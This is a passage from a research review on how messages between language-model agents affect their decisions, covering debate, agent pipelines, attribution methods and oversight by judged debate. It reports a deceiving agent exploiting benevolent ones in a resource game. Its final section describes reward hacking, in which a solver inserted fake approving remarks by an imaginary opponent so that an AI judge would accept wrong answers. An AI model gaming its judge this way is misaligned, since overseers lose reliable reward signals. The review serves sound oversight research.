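On a quality scale from 0 to 1, debate scored 0.012 higher than independent work when all the agents were the same model, and 0.078 lower when they were different models. Ann and colleagues acknowledge that independent work by different models is a harder baseline to beat, and most settings had only five runs. They did not replace any messages, so we can't tell from the scores which message did harm. Messages seem to have helped when a fault was easy to find, such as an overweight selection of items for a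 knapsack. On that problem, mixed debating teams produced a valid solution in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for single-model teams. On a problem whose rule was harder to check, mixed teams produced a valid solution in 0 of 10 runs and single-model teams in 6.

Games give clearer evidence that messages change behaviour quickly. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, pairs of small models played four games for ten rounds, with or without exchanging one sentence before each move. Agents switched moves between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them, so communication made them change less. Much of the average reduction came from two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, which mostly alternated between the two moves when they had no messages. The reductions for the other two models were 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.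 *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study from the same laboratory, found that the alternation persisted at temperature 0, so random sampling doesn't explain it, and that it mostly vanished once the agents could talk.

These comparisons turn the whole channel on or off, and an agent with a channel also writes its own messages. As mentioned earlier, removing only the partner's latest message hardly changed Granite's expected switching, but access to the channel reduced its actual switching by 73.5 points. Earlier messages may explain the difference, or Granite may keep to a plan once it has written one down.

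*Cheap Talk* isolated the effect of content by inserting one of two standard messages, one about mutual benefit and the other self-interested. For Gemma 2 9B, the self-interested message raised expected switching by 11.9 points relative to the mutual-benefit message when the partner had just cooperated, and lowered it by 24.3 points when the partner had not. The message clearly affected the model's behavior, and the direction of the effect depended on what the partner had just done.

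Strong influence can harm the agents being influenced. Tirapongprasert and colleagues had three benevolent agents and one instructed to deceive play a game about maintaining a shared resource. Letting the agents exchange messages raised the deceiver's payoff per round from 3.76 to 7.13 and lowered each benevolent agent's from 2.14 to 1.38.

### What might explain the difference

Part of the gap between Qian's debaters and those of Hao and colleagues comes from what each study counted. Qian included every question, while Hao and colleagues kept only those on which the agents initially disagreed, about a fifth of the total. If no agent would have changed its answer on the unanimous questions, Hao and colleagues' 50.56% becomes about 11% of all answers, compared with 3.4% to 7.8% for Qian's members. The true figure would be somewhat higher, since a few agents would surely have changed their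 answers on unanimous questions, but the two studies' results are much closer than they first appear.

Models seem to change their positions even on questions without a right answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models assign blame in the 1,000 everyday disputes that had most divided users of a Reddit forum. When both models gave verdicts at the same time and could then revise them, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 0.6% of disputes against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Gemini changed in 41.2%. The two had initially disagreed in only 46.4% of disputes, so Gemini gave up its first verdict in almost nine out of ten disagreements and GPT-4.1 in about one in eighty. The study did not test models without peers, so an unknown share of Gemini's changes may come from being asked again.

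Whether a model has already stated a position seems to matter more. GPT-4.1, which hardly ever changed its verdict, became highly conforming when the models spoke in turn and it could see another verdict before giving its first. Hao and colleagues found a similar effect with no other models involved. On 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's answers differed 22.4% of the time when it answered the same question twice from scratch, but only 8.8% of the time when it saw its previous answer and was asked to answer again. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, report that choosing an answer makes models more confident in it and so more resistant to changing it. But they also found that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them, so models don't always keep an answer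 they have stated.

In Qian's debates, members could see their own initial answers throughout. Qwen gave its chosen option an average probability of 45.9% when it had read only the question, and 93.0% once its own answer was in the conversation. This comparison is loose because the later input also contained the peer's messages, and because the models had reasoned before choosing their answers but not before these probabilities were measured. A simple, direct test would be to delete the member's initial answer from its input, or attribute it to someone else, and rerun the turn.

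Similarity between the models explains their stated disagreement better than their choices. Mixed pairs expressed far more disagreement than copies of Terra, but changed options in 4.8% of turns, compared with 4.1% for the copies. Having the same information may matter more than being similar models. All of Qian's members worked from the same question and had no tools, so a peer could seldom tell them anything new. In a game, by contrast, the recipient doesn't know its partner's next move. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) fits this explanation. In its single-round games, messages mattered less in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the better choice whatever the partner does, than in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the better choice only if the partner cooperates too. Qian recommends giving debaters different information or tools for this reason, but has not tested it.

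The wording of a prompt affects how often models change their answers. When Hao and colleagues changed a single instruction from "answer this question again" to "reconsider this question", the share of changed answers rose from 8.8% to 16.7% (95% interval for the difference 4.4 to 11.6 points). Qian's prompt discouraged changes with an instruction about each member's position: "do not change it merely because you were asked to report it". This instruction could explain a good part of the stability in Qian's debates, but nobody has run them without it.

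Models also differ in how often they change their answers. When asked to reconsider MMLU-Pro questions without seeing their peers' answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed less often (47.8%) when it saw its peers' answers. Qian's debaters were also newer than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 and reasoned before each turn. On present evidence, a stated position and the wording of the prompt look like the strongest candidates for explaining why the rates differ, and the choice of model may determine how much each one matters.

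### Whether the debaters should have moved

A debating model is not wrong to keep its position if nobody gives it a good reason to change. Qian does not claim that members should have switched. The forced opponents had to attack whatever conclusion they were given, often one that both sides had sincerely held, so ignoring their arguments may have been good judgement.

Models can also easily be persuaded to adopt wrong answers, a kind of flexibility that would not improve Qian's committees. Hao and colleagues showed models a wrong answer from an invented peer, on questions selected because GPT-4o had seemed likely to be misled. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when the peer only stated it and in 87.0% when the peer added a plausible but false explanation. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adding the explanation raised the rate from 20.0% to 37.2%.

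Qian's members also seemed able to respond to a relevant point. Asked about homosexuality, Terra first chose "not a moral issue", reasoning that an orientation doesn't need approval. Inkling argued that survey respondents take the question to be about relationships and whether to condemn them. Terra accepted this and switched to "morally acceptable". One exchange can't show that the argument caused the switch, but the argument was relevant and could have done so.

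The objection does leave a problem for anyone who treats expressed disagreement as a sign that models have examined each other's views. In these debates, one line of instruction could change the rate of strong agreement by 60 points or more, and forcing a peer to object tripled the rate of qualified disagreement while barely changing which options the models chose. A transcript full of objections could therefore come from models that weighed every argument or from models that would have kept their option whatever they read. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to vary the quality of the argument, for instance by adding to some messages a fact that ought to change the answer and to others an irrelevant fact of the same length. A model that weighs arguments should change its option more often after reading the relevant fact.

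## Messages passed along chains of tool-using agents

In an agent pipeline, each agent has a fixed role and passes its work to the next. For example, a planner might write a plan, a coding agent turn it into a program, and a reviewer check the result. The receiver often has evidence of its own, such as a database, documents or the output of a tool, whereas debaters usually work from the same question and information. The receiver may also be about to do something hard to undo, such as making a payment.

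Agents in a pipeline can get information from sources other than messages. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), the first agent read a set of planted comments, and the agents then passed a judgement along a chain. The comments shifted the first agent's judgement, and hiding them from the later agents cut the shift by 54% over two handoffs. Changing only the message would have left the later agents able to read the comments themselves.

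Messages also leave things out. According to *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026), recommended designs have subagents return condensed summaries to a lead agent. Swapping one summary for another tests whether the lead agent uses the summary. Testing whether the omitted facts would have changed its decision also requires giving it the subagent's full findings. A sender may also wrongly decide not to send a message at all, which is one of the errors discussed in *Communication Boundary Failures in Multi-Agent Language Models*. A test that starts from a sent message can't detect this error.

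### Intervening at one handoff

To test one message in a chain, the experimenter saves everything else the receiver gets. In a pipeline, that includes every file and database record the receiver can open, since earlier agents may have changed any of them. The experimenter must also decide whether to stop at the receiver's next action or let the chain continue.

Zhu's experiment on policy violations, described earlier, ended with a single action. Each task came in two versions that differed in one fact, such as whether somebody had given a required approval. The last agent chose one of three scripts: check the requirement and then act, act at once, or do nothing. A program then ran the chosen script in both versions. Acting at once completes the task if the approval exists and breaks the policy if it doesn't, so the program could score both usefulness and safety without an AI judge.

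On tasks that the last agent could complete safely by itself, the real message made violations more common, but it also raised the success rate in the harmless version. Zhu built another 12 tasks in which only an earlier agent knew how to look up the requirement. On these, the real message raised the rate of safe completion by 74.2 percentage points compared with no message, and lowered violations by 10.0 points. Because Zhu designed these tasks to depend on the message, the result confirms that the test can detect a useful message, but doesn't show how often working pipelines need one.

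### Right answers lost to wrong drafts

A receiver with good evidence of its own may still follow a bad message. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a two-agent pipeline in which one agent drafts an answer and the other reviews it. In the main comparison, the reviewer had the material it needed, such as the relevant paragraphs or a full description of a database, and received either no draft, the original draft, or a draft rewritten to reach the opposite conclusion.

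The 750 tasks came from five benchmarks. BIRD tasks require writing database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA contain questions that require facts from several passages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the drafts in the main experiment, and five models acted as receivers. The researchers counted a receiver as able to solve a task alone if it was right in at least two of three runs without a draft.

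Working alone, receivers could solve the task in 2,667 of the 3,750 task-receiver pairs. With the original draft, they got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong. The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 on database queries, where it failed 24 of the 75 tasks it could solve alone.

The drafts also corrected many mistakes. Adding up the published counts for every benchmark except DROP gives these totals:

| Receiver | Right alone | Of these, wrong with the draft | Wrong alone | Of these, right with the draft | Net change |
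|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 361 | 43 (11.9%) | 269 | 74 (27.5%) | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 388 | 50 (12.9%) | 242 | 72 (29.8%) | +22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 455 | 76 (16.7%) | 175 | 27 (15.4%) | −49 |
| GLM-5 | 483 | 54 (11.2%) | 147 | 12 (8.2%) | −42 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 497 | 51 (10.3%) | 133 | 17 (12.8%) | −34 |

The two weakest receivers gained from the drafts and the three strongest lost. The strong receivers probably gained less because they had less to learn from a small model, but they were not much better at keeping their right answers after seeing its drafts. Qwen3.6-Plus, which solved the most tasks alone, still lost 10.3% of its right answers. This comparison is rough, because each receiver's rate covers a different set of tasks. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because most benchmarks' prompts in the condition without a draft still had fields for another agent's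 reasoning and answer, filled in with "N/A", which could have confused some receivers.

The 11.1% covers tasks with right drafts as well as wrong ones, so it understates the danger of a wrong draft. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini received 100 wrong drafts. In 37 cases it ignored the error and answered correctly. In another 23 it copied the error, although it could have answered correctly alone. Its preservation rate was only about 60% (37 of these 60 cases).

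Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the lost answers, from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. In 77 of them (94%), the receiver had switched to the specific wrong answer in the draft. A receiver that was merely confused would have made more varied mistakes. Gong and colleagues did not audit database queries, where receivers most often gave up right answers.

The reversed drafts provide more direct evidence that receivers followed the content. These are GPT-4o-mini's average scores as a receiver, where 100 means that every answer matched the correct one:

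| Questions | No draft | Original draft | Reversed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, original draft right | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| HotpotQA, original draft wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| MuSiQue, original draft right | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |
| MuSiQue, original draft wrong | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |

In all 11 combinations of receiver and question set tested, making a right draft wrong lowered the score and making a wrong draft right raised it. These rewrites changed part of the reasoning as well as the conclusion. In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. The three receivers then lost between 2% and 25% of their right answers on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but only 1 of 113 on database queries. On database queries, a wrong conclusion may therefore persuade a receiver only if the reasoning supports it. *Upstream Influence* similarly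 found that agents mostly discounted a judgement that reached them without its reasoning.

### Labels, order and second attempts

Gong and colleagues tested three explanations for why receivers might follow a draft: they defer to a teammate, they read the draft before forming a view, or reviewing anything leads them to change some answers at random.

For the first, they took HotpotQA questions that a receiver could answer alone but the sender had got wrong, and varied how they introduced the draft. The table counts right answers that became wrong:

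| How the prompt introduces the draft | GPT-4o-mini (64 questions) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (64) | Kimi K2.6 (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From a teammate | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| From an unverified tool | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| No source given | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| From a teammate, but the evidence takes precedence | 16 | 7 | 4 |

The label made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the receiver to put the evidence first. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, equivalence tests showed that most differences between the labels were within five percentage points. Kimi changed too few answers for a firm conclusion. In the *Cheap Talk* games, however, a message's label made a large difference, so the lack of a detectable effect here may not extend beyond factual questions.

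Having the receiver answer before it saw the draft did not help either. The receiver still benefited from correct drafts and followed incorrect ones, whereas the debaters described earlier tended to keep positions they had already stated.

To control for the effect of a second attempt, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the same two-step review with and without a draft on 400 HotpotQA questions. When the draft was wrong, the receiver answered 34 questions correctly only without it and 5 correctly only with it, so reviewing its answer can't explain the damage. Reading yes-or-no answers more leniently removed only some of the apparent reversals, so format changes can't fully explain the damage either.

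Step-by-step reasoning was an unreliable defence. When the researchers planted an error in the draft, reasoning lowered the rate at which DeepSeek gave up right answers on HotpotQA from 45% to 9%. But when the sender had made the error itself, reasoning did not significantly lower that rate for any of the four models tested, and GPT-5.4's rate rose from 15% to 32%. An experimenter who tested a safeguard only on planted errors could easily overestimate how well it works.

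Reading the receiver's written reasoning is also a poor way to judge influence. In nearly all of the 60 cases that the researchers annotated from DeepSeek and Kimi, the receiver cited relevant evidence but still adopted the wrong answer. In one, DeepSeek had to decide which of two film directors was from the US. It noted that Wayne Wang was born in Hong Kong and W. D. Richter in Connecticut, remarked that the draft "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and then chose Wang "for consistency".

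### Why a message that can be ignored should not hurt

A standard result in decision theory is that extra information can't make an ideal decision-maker worse off on average, as long as ignoring it costs nothing. Economists call this condition free disposal. If *u(a)* is the payoff from action *a*, then

$$\sum_m p(m)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid m]\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_m p(m)\,E[u(a)\mid m]=\max_a E[u(a)]$$

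The left side is the average payoff when the receiver chooses the best action after each message. The right side is the payoff from the best action without any message. The left side can't be smaller, because the receiver could always ignore the message and take that action.

This applies on average, not to every decision. Suppose a receiver answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly by itself, the sender answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. The receiver should follow the sender whenever they disagree. This raises its accuracy to 90%, even though it gives up a right answer on 8% of all questions, a tenth of those it would have answered correctly alone. An overturn rate of 11.1% is therefore not by itself evidence of bad judgement. If the sender were right only 60% of the time, the receiver should ignore it, because following it would lower the receiver's accuracy from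 80% to 60%.

When the receiver had its own evidence, the drafts changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 percentage points over all 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark (95% interval −4.1 to 3.3). That average is compatible with free disposal, but the effect varied widely between combinations. The drafts significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of the 20 combinations outside DROP, and six of these results remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. GLM-5, for example, lost 12.7 points on database queries and would have done better to ignore every draft.

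The theorem assumes that the receiver knows how reliable the sender is, but these receivers had no record of earlier drafts to judge from. Misplaced trust could explain much of the harm. It explains less fully why receivers on HotpotQA followed the draft just as often when prompted to put the evidence first.

When Gong and colleagues also removed the evidence, drafts became more useful in all 25 combinations. For example, a draft raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on queries from 4.7% to 31.3% without the database description, but only from 38.7% to 40.0% with it. That difference alone could mean that the drafts repeated information in the description, but a receiver that treated the drafts as redundant would not have followed the reversed ones.

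### What it costs to remove messages

On tasks where the draft was wrong, hiding it from the receiver raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 10.9 points for database queries, 6.7 for MuSiQue and 1.7 for 2WikiMultihopQA. But hiding only the wrong drafts requires knowing which ones are wrong. Hiding all drafts lowered the scores by 1.3, 7.7 and 21.8 points respectively, because the receiver lost the right drafts too.

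A program that detects errors can help if enough of the drafts it flags are really wrong. Let *G* be the average gain from hiding a wrong draft and *L* the average loss from hiding a right one. If a share *p* of the flagged drafts are wrong, hiding them pays off when

$$pG>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

For database queries, *G* is 10.9 and *L* is 20.7, so at least 66% of flagged drafts must be wrong. For 2WikiMultihopQA, *G* is 1.7 and *L* is 25.4, so the threshold is 94%. When Gong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector, 91.8% of the database drafts it flagged were wrong, and hiding them raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, 35.0% of the flagged drafts were wrong, and hiding them lowered the score from 74.2 to 73.0.

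A draft with a wrong answer may still contain something useful. When Kimi K2.6 wrote the drafts for MuSiQue, its wrong drafts raised the receiver's score by 10.5 points on average. They lowered the score by 22.8 points on questions the receiver could answer alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on those it couldn't, which were much more common. In 86% of the cases where a wrong draft helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in the draft's reasoning. Removing only the final answer might therefore work better than hiding the whole draft.

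### Removing a whole agent

Developers more often test a pipeline by removing an entire agent and running the rest. If *v(C)* is the average success rate of a team made up of the agents in *C*, and *A* is the full team, the leave-one-out score of agent *i* is *v(A)* − *v(A* without *i)*. This score can miss the value of agents that back each other up. If either of two reviewers would find every bug alone, removing one makes no difference, so both score zero, even though removing both would greatly lower the success rate.

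The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over all the smaller teams it could join:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq A\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

Each reviewer contributes 1 when it joins an empty team and 0 when it joins the other reviewer, so each gets one half. The disadvantage is that the experimenter has to run every possible team.

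Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared such methods on teams of GPT-5.4 agents that planned, searched, wrote code and did office tasks. The two scores usually ranked agents similarly. The main exception was the office tasks, where two agents had the same role and the rank correlation between the scores was only 0.10 to 0.50. Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens.

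Neither score measures the effect of a message. Removing an agent also removes its tool calls, file edits and any scheduling it does for the others. If a team can't run without its coordinator, the coordinator will seem vital even when the others ignore its advice. When Lu and colleagues replaced an agent's model but kept its role, importance was spread more evenly among the agents in teams with a coordinator. The scores also depend on which outcome the experimenter measures. In a team of medical agents, replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the team's score on medical ethics.

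Researchers can save computation by asking an AI judge what would have happened without an agent, instead of rerunning the task. Lu and colleagues compared four judges' estimates with reruns on PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft. The judges were wrong in 30% to 52% of individual cases, mostly because they expected the team to succeed without the agent when it failed.

They measured the fit with *R*², which is 1 for perfect estimates and negative when the estimates are worse than guessing the average success rate for every team. It was negative in 14 of 16 combinations of judge and team structure. GPT-5.4, which also ran the agents, had the lowest *R*² of the four judges for every structure. The judges ranked teams with a central coordinator fairly well, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.80, but their estimates were too inaccurate to replace a rerun.

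### Deleting one kind of content

A finer test removes part of each message. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) had a language model label the sentences in agents' messages as answers, reasoning, verification, references to another agent's work, or statements that an answer was unchanged. They then masked one category at a time and reran 4,133 tasks with each of five team designs and two Qwen2.5 models. Each team had three agents and no tools. As a control, they masked random text of the same average length, which changed accuracy by about one point or less.

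The reported effects change direction between team designs. With one model on mathematics, masking the reasoning reportedly raised accuracy by 18.1 points in a chain of agents without assigned roles and lowered it by 18.6 points in a chain with them. But some of these figures can't be changes in accuracy over the full set of tasks. One reported gain of 70.42 points starts from a baseline of 34.88%, which would bring accuracy to over 100%. In another case, masking a kind of statement that appeared in only 0.05% of messages supposedly changed accuracy by 35 points.

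The counts of individual tasks are more plausible. Masking the reasoning turned success into failure in 5.7% of tasks, more than masking any other category did, and masking references did so in 4.8%. Masking the stated answers turned failure into success more often than it turned success into failure. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that receivers tend to copy a stated answer, though Chun and Ahmed did not check whether copying was the reason.

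### Changes that matter only in combination

Deleting or corrupting one item at a time misses any item that has a backup, such as a review that only repeats a test report. The theory of actual causality handles such cases. It asks which facts caused a particular outcome, as opposed to what usually causes outcomes of that kind. A set of facts counts as a cause if it meets three conditions:

- The facts and the outcome both occurred.
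- Changing all the facts in the set, perhaps with some other facts held fixed, would have changed the outcome.
- No smaller part of the set would meet the second condition.

Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAM*, applied this idea to MetaGPT, a system in which agents with roles such as product manager write software together. They divided the agents' intermediate work into 12 features, including the problem statement, the data structures and the programming language. For each problem MetaGPT had solved, they had a language model write plausible but wrong versions of these features, substituted them into the pipeline, and checked whether the final program still worked. They first changed features one at a time, then in combinations of up to five, with at most 100 runs per problem.

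Each feature's score was the sum of (1/*k*)² over every minimal combination of *k* features that included it and broke the program, averaged over problems. A feature that breaks the program alone scores 1, and one that does so only together with another feature scores a quarter. The problem statement and the data structures ranked among the top five features in all 12 pairings of model and benchmark.

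Features differed in how often they mattered alone. Of the minimal combinations that included the problem statement, 97.1% contained nothing else. For the programming language, the figure was 21.2%, so in the other 78.8% a wrong language broke the program only if something else was wrong too. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that features can be individually sound but incompatible with each other. Redundancy between features seems at least as good an explanation, since the agents coped with each error alone and failed only when both were present.

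The rankings agreed well with those of human annotators (correlations between 0.76 and 0.91). They also helped people repair failures, which is a better test. When people improved the three highest-ranked features in failed runs, 73.6% of the programs worked, compared with 27.8% for three random features and 39.4% for the three longest. AI judges did much worse at finding the cause of a failure from the record. On 100 failed runs, the best of three judges agreed with the human annotators 41% of the time.

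The method measures whether an error in a feature breaks the program, so it misses content that agents use in ways that don't affect correctness. The search is incomplete because the limit on runs makes it skip combinations that look unpromising. Lyu and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but if a program still failed by chance, the failure could be mistaken for an effect.

### What annotated failures can miss

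Annotation takes much less work than intervention and can cover many kinds of system. Cemri and colleagues defined 14 types of failure and labelled records from seven agent frameworks. Their figure for agents ignoring another agent's input is only 1.9%, but this does not mean that agents nearly always use what they receive.

An annotator sees one run and has to guess what would have happened with a different message. If the receiver repeats the advice and then does what it would have done anyway, the conversation shows no sign that it ignored the advice. Cemri and colleagues warn that similar-looking failures can have different causes. Across all failure types, their AI annotator found only 77% of the failures that people had marked.

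Some of the records do not indicate where one agent stops and another starts, which makes it hard to tell whether one agent ignored another. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, reports that 597 of the 1,642 records came from a framework called AG2, and that 95% of those do not mark these boundaries.

The labels also apply to whole runs, not single handoffs. The broader category of misalignment between agents, which includes ignored input, appears in 53.3% of records. If each handoff failed independently with probability *q*, a run with *h* handoffs would contain at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*h*. At a rate of 53.3%, 22% of handoffs would fail if each run had three, but only 7% if each had ten. Two pipelines with the same label rate can therefore differ greatly in how often a single handoff fails.

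Even a failure that an annotator correctly identifies may not have caused the bad outcome. Pitre and colleagues used an annotator that did not know the outcome to label 500 debates that ended in the right answer, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Failures to recover from an error were much more common in failed debates (94% compared with 37%), but a debate that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover.

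Annotation is still useful for choosing which handoffs to test. An experimenter could collect the runs labelled as ignored input, restore each one to the moment before the handoff, and rerun the receiver with and without the message. The experimenter should do the same for a sample of runs in which the receiver seemed to take the advice, since annotators are least likely to suspect a problem in those.

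### Newer models

Most of the controlled experiments on pipelines used small or older models. Lyu and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o-mini and two open coding models, and Chun and Ahmed used models from the Qwen2.5 family. But Lu and colleagues ran their agents on GPT-5.4, and one of Zhu's four models was Claude Sonnet 5. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown how often those models follow or ignore messages in a pipeline. Gong and colleagues' totals give little reason to expect that greater ability alone will stop receivers from copying wrong drafts.

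To find out whether newer receivers make better use of messages, an experimenter would have to give old and new receivers the same messages and the same evidence. Results from a full pipeline would not answer this question, because a new model's earlier agents would also write different messages. In Zhu's exploratory analysis, differences between models largely corresponded to whether their messages had recommended a check or immediate action.

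## What oversight by debate needs from the debaters' messages

In judged debate, the debaters' messages matter if they change the judge's verdict. Unlike in peer debate, the debaters never have to change their own answers.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems more capable than their supervisors. Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to follow an argument about it. Two systems each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, false answers lose debates, and training should teach both systems to be honest.

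"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on vacation. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a point the judge can settle. Debaters have to keep to their positions, so one that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses.

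Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two debating programs, one honest and one dishonest, saw the whole image and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 74.4% of the time when the debaters chose them. When the dishonest debater had to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, though the judge then had to compare only two digits instead of ten. The debaters also couldn't lie about a pixel, whereas a debater that writes prose can make things up.

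### The links of influence

In a common form of judged debate, one system, the solver, proposes an answer. A critic attacks it, the solver may reply, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. For the exchange to work as intended, each step has to depend on the ones before it:

| What has to respond | What fails otherwise | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The criticism, to the actual claim | The critic raises the same objections to right and wrong answers, so they don't help the judge tell them apart | Plant an error in a correct solution and see whether the critic now points to it |
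| The reply, to the actual criticism | The solver only repeats its case, and false objections go unanswered | Substitute a criticism of a different step and see whether the reply deals with that step |
| The verdict, to the claim, criticism and reply | The judge decides as it would have without the debate | Remove each message in turn, or replace it with one from another debate |
| The verdict, to substance more than style | The debater that writes more, speaks last or sounds surer wins | Vary length, order and confidence while keeping the argument the same, then do the reverse |

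A judge that believes every objection would also pass the third test. As in peer debate, the experimenter therefore has to check that valid criticisms sway the judge more than invalid ones. Errors that the solver made by itself are worth including in the first test, because safeguards in agent pipelines sometimes worked on planted errors but not on natural ones.

A critic can also influence the verdict by choosing what the judge looks at. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about a large change to a program. The critic objects to one function, then to one step within it, and finally to the version of a library that the step relies on. The judge only has to check the version number. To test this influence, an experimenter could replace the critic's choice with a random one. If a solution has 20 steps and one error,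 a step chosen at random will be the wrong one 5% of the time, so a useful critic must find the error more often than that.

### A right verdict that owes nothing to the debate

Suppose a solver claims that the billing program from the earlier example invoices every customer. The critic objects that the loop misses the last one, and the solver replies that the last line of the file is blank. The judge, who manages the billing department, made up her mind before reading any of this, because the last customer phoned that morning to ask where the invoice was. She rules for the critic, but she would have done the same if the critic had raised an irrelevant objection. The criticism was accurate and the verdict was right, so the transcript looks like successful oversight even though the criticism did not affect the verdict.

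A high average accuracy can hide many such cases. If a judge already knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions, and is right on a share *a* of the others after the debate, its accuracy is

$$A = k + (1-k)\,a$$

A judge that can answer 80% of the questions alone and guesses between two options on the rest will be right 90% of the time, even if the debates have no effect. On the questions it can't answer alone, which are the ones debate is meant for, it will be right only half the time. A test of oversight therefore needs questions of this kind and a record of what the judge decides without the debate.

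### Whether an unused rebuttal can still deter

The strongest objection to these tests is that the debate may have changed the solver's behavior earlier, during training. Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training. Once training is over, the solver can state its answer without a debate. If the critic has exposed false answers often enough, the solver will have stopped giving them, and the critic will have little left to expose. An experimenter who then removed the criticisms might find that no verdict changed and conclude that they had no effect, even though they had made the solver honest.

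This is a good reason not to judge a critic only by its effect on a fully trained solver. But deterrence still depends on influence. A false answer becomes less rewarding only if, at some point in training, the judge rejects it because of what the critic wrote. These invented acceptance rates show what the critic has to achieve:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Advantage of being right |
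|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| A critic that objects to everything | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| A critic that finds real errors | 85% | 30% | 55 points |

A fall in the solver's reward is not evidence that a critic deters wrong answers, because the critic that objects to everything lowers the reward a great deal without giving the solver any extra incentive to be right.

One way to test for deterrence is to give the critic false answers, either planted or taken from earlier in training, and see whether its criticisms make the judge reject them. If the criticisms don't have this effect, they can't be what keeps the solver honest now. The test would also reveal a problem that Irving and colleagues foresaw, in which debaters become honest, forget how to counter a lie, and then start losing to liars again.

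Another test, which takes more compute, is to train a second solver with criticisms taken from other problems, much as Lowe and colleagues scrambled messages between game-playing agents. If the content of the criticisms deters false answers, the solver trained with the real criticisms should be right more often than the second solver when each works alone.

### Training with and without a critic

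*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judges answers and its verdicts serve as the reward. The model in training may learn reward hacking, which means exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

The researchers at Google DeepMind used competition-style mathematics problems. They knew the answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison. The solver was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which also played the critic in the debate condition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not learn during the experiment. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

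| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a criticism | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. It made more difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained a good guide to correctness for much longer. This is useful because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

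The solver trained without a critic learned to write imaginary remarks by the judge or an opponent into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, it did so about 90% of the time. One problem asked in how many different orders a secretary might type the letters remaining after lunch. The solver answered 128 and added comments in which "Bob", an imaginary opponent, found the logic sound, so the solution read as if it had survived a debate. The judge accepted it. The right answer is 704, since the secretary could have typed the last letter before lunch or received it partway through the afternoon.

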